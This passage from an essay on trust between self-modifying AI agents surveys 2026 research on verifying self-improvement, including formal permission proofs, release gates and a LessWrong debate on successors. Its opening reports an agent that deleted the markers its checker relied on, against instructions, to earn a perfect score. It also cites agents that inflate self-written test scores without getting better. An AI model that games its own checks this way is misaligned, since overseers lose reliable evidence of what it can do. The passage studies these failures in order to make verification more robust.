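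Another agent got a perfect score after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions not to change the markers. The model could still make up results, but the checker no longer had any markers to find. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and report that such gaming happened more often when the functions were visible.

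B faces the same risk if A can influence the tests of A's next version. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studied agents that edit both their strategy and the tests for it. The agents could raise their test scores without improving the strategy they later used. Weaker agents often overwrote useful strategies and kept easy tests. Stronger agents were more stable but still misjudged how they would perform when conditions changed. B should therefore write the tests itself and run them on a machine A can't alter, though the tests will cover only the situations B has thought of.

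According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants. This is closer to the Gödel machine's focus on long-term results, but it still relies on tests.

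*EvoUndo* (2026) studies whether an agent's changes to itself can be reversed. A model writes both the change and a program to undo it, and the researchers test whether the undo program works from a range of starting states. Undoing a change helps B if B discovers the problem before the payment is due, but it can't reverse an attack.

### What recent systems prove about their own changes

Some systems built in 2026 do use formal proof, but for narrower properties than usefulness or good intentions. In L3M, an agent that keeps repeating a task can write a program for it, which the system adds to the agent's tools. The program must declare the permissions it needs, and L3M enforces those limits. L3M is written in Lean, and Eisenach and colleagues prove that a program it accepts uses only operations on an approved list, so the agent can gain new abilities without gaining new authority.

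They also prove that a new agent never starts with more authority than the agent that created it, and that no agent can grant itself authority. Spending is similarly limited. If an agent with a budget of 100 lends 40 to a second, which lends 15 to a third, the three together can't spend more than 100. The proof covers one batch of loans, and would have to be extended to cover later loans and repayments.

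These theorems avoid the Löbian obstacle because they don't depend on the new agent's reasoning. The system enforces the limits even if the agent plans badly or its goals have changed. For the same reason, the theorems support only some of the promises A might make. If A has no authority over a shared fund, its new tools and helpers have none either, so B can rely on a promise that they won't spend the money. But if A has promised to pay, B needs to know that A will use the authority it has, and the theorems don't prove that it will.

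The proofs also have gaps. The check on new programs covers only the operations they name directly, and it relies on Lean to translate the programs correctly. The system's design prevents agents from forging permissions, but no theorem proves this. A human can widen an agent's authority later, so B would have to trust A's operator or share control of the permissions.

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies a similar approach to successive versions of a system called Antaḥkaraṇa. Its developers keep a small set of safety rules in force across releases. They used a computer to verify, on a simplified model of the system, that actions can't bypass its controls, so B would also need evidence that the running code matches the model. For each new safety rule, they check that the verifier rejects deliberately broken models. A test like this could expose a checker that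 had stopped detecting failures, like the one in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

### Is a successor just another partner?

In 2017, a participant on LessWrong argued that self-modification is a game between an agent and its successor. An AI has to rely on an agent it can't fully predict when it changes itself, just as it does when it cooperates with a stranger. A good theory of cooperation between AIs would then also show how an AI could change itself safely, and neither problem could be much easier than the other.

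Another participant replied that a stranger can send fake source code, while an agent knows the goals of a successor it builds. Someone else agreed that faking isn't a problem here, since the agent can build its successor inside a virtual machine and observe it in detail, but added that the agent may still be unable to work out what the code will do. Others said that parents have only a vague idea of what their children will want, and that a successor becomes a separate agent once it has experiences its maker doesn't observe.

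The reply is right about the evidence available. A knows exactly which program it is installing and on which machine, and it can choose a design that is easy to check and stay in control until it has finished testing. B has none of these advantages when it meets A as a stranger, but Freeman's procedure gives B many of them, because B watches A's replacement being built from the first component. An update can therefore be a good time for B to renew its evidence. If A updates every day, though, B would have to attend a construction every day, so the procedure suits rare, major changes better than continuous learning.

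The Löbian obstacle arises even when A is certain what its successor A₁'s program is. One participant suggested that if an AI could build a successor it understood perfectly, it would also have a method for determining whether two programs are compatible, and strangers could use that method on each other.

FairBots offer a more modest approach to both problems. When two of them use equally strong proof systems, neither can prove that everything the other proves is true, but each needs to prove only one thing about what the other will do. A may likewise be able to prove that A₁ will make a particular payment, even if it can't prove that all of A₁'s reasoning is sound.
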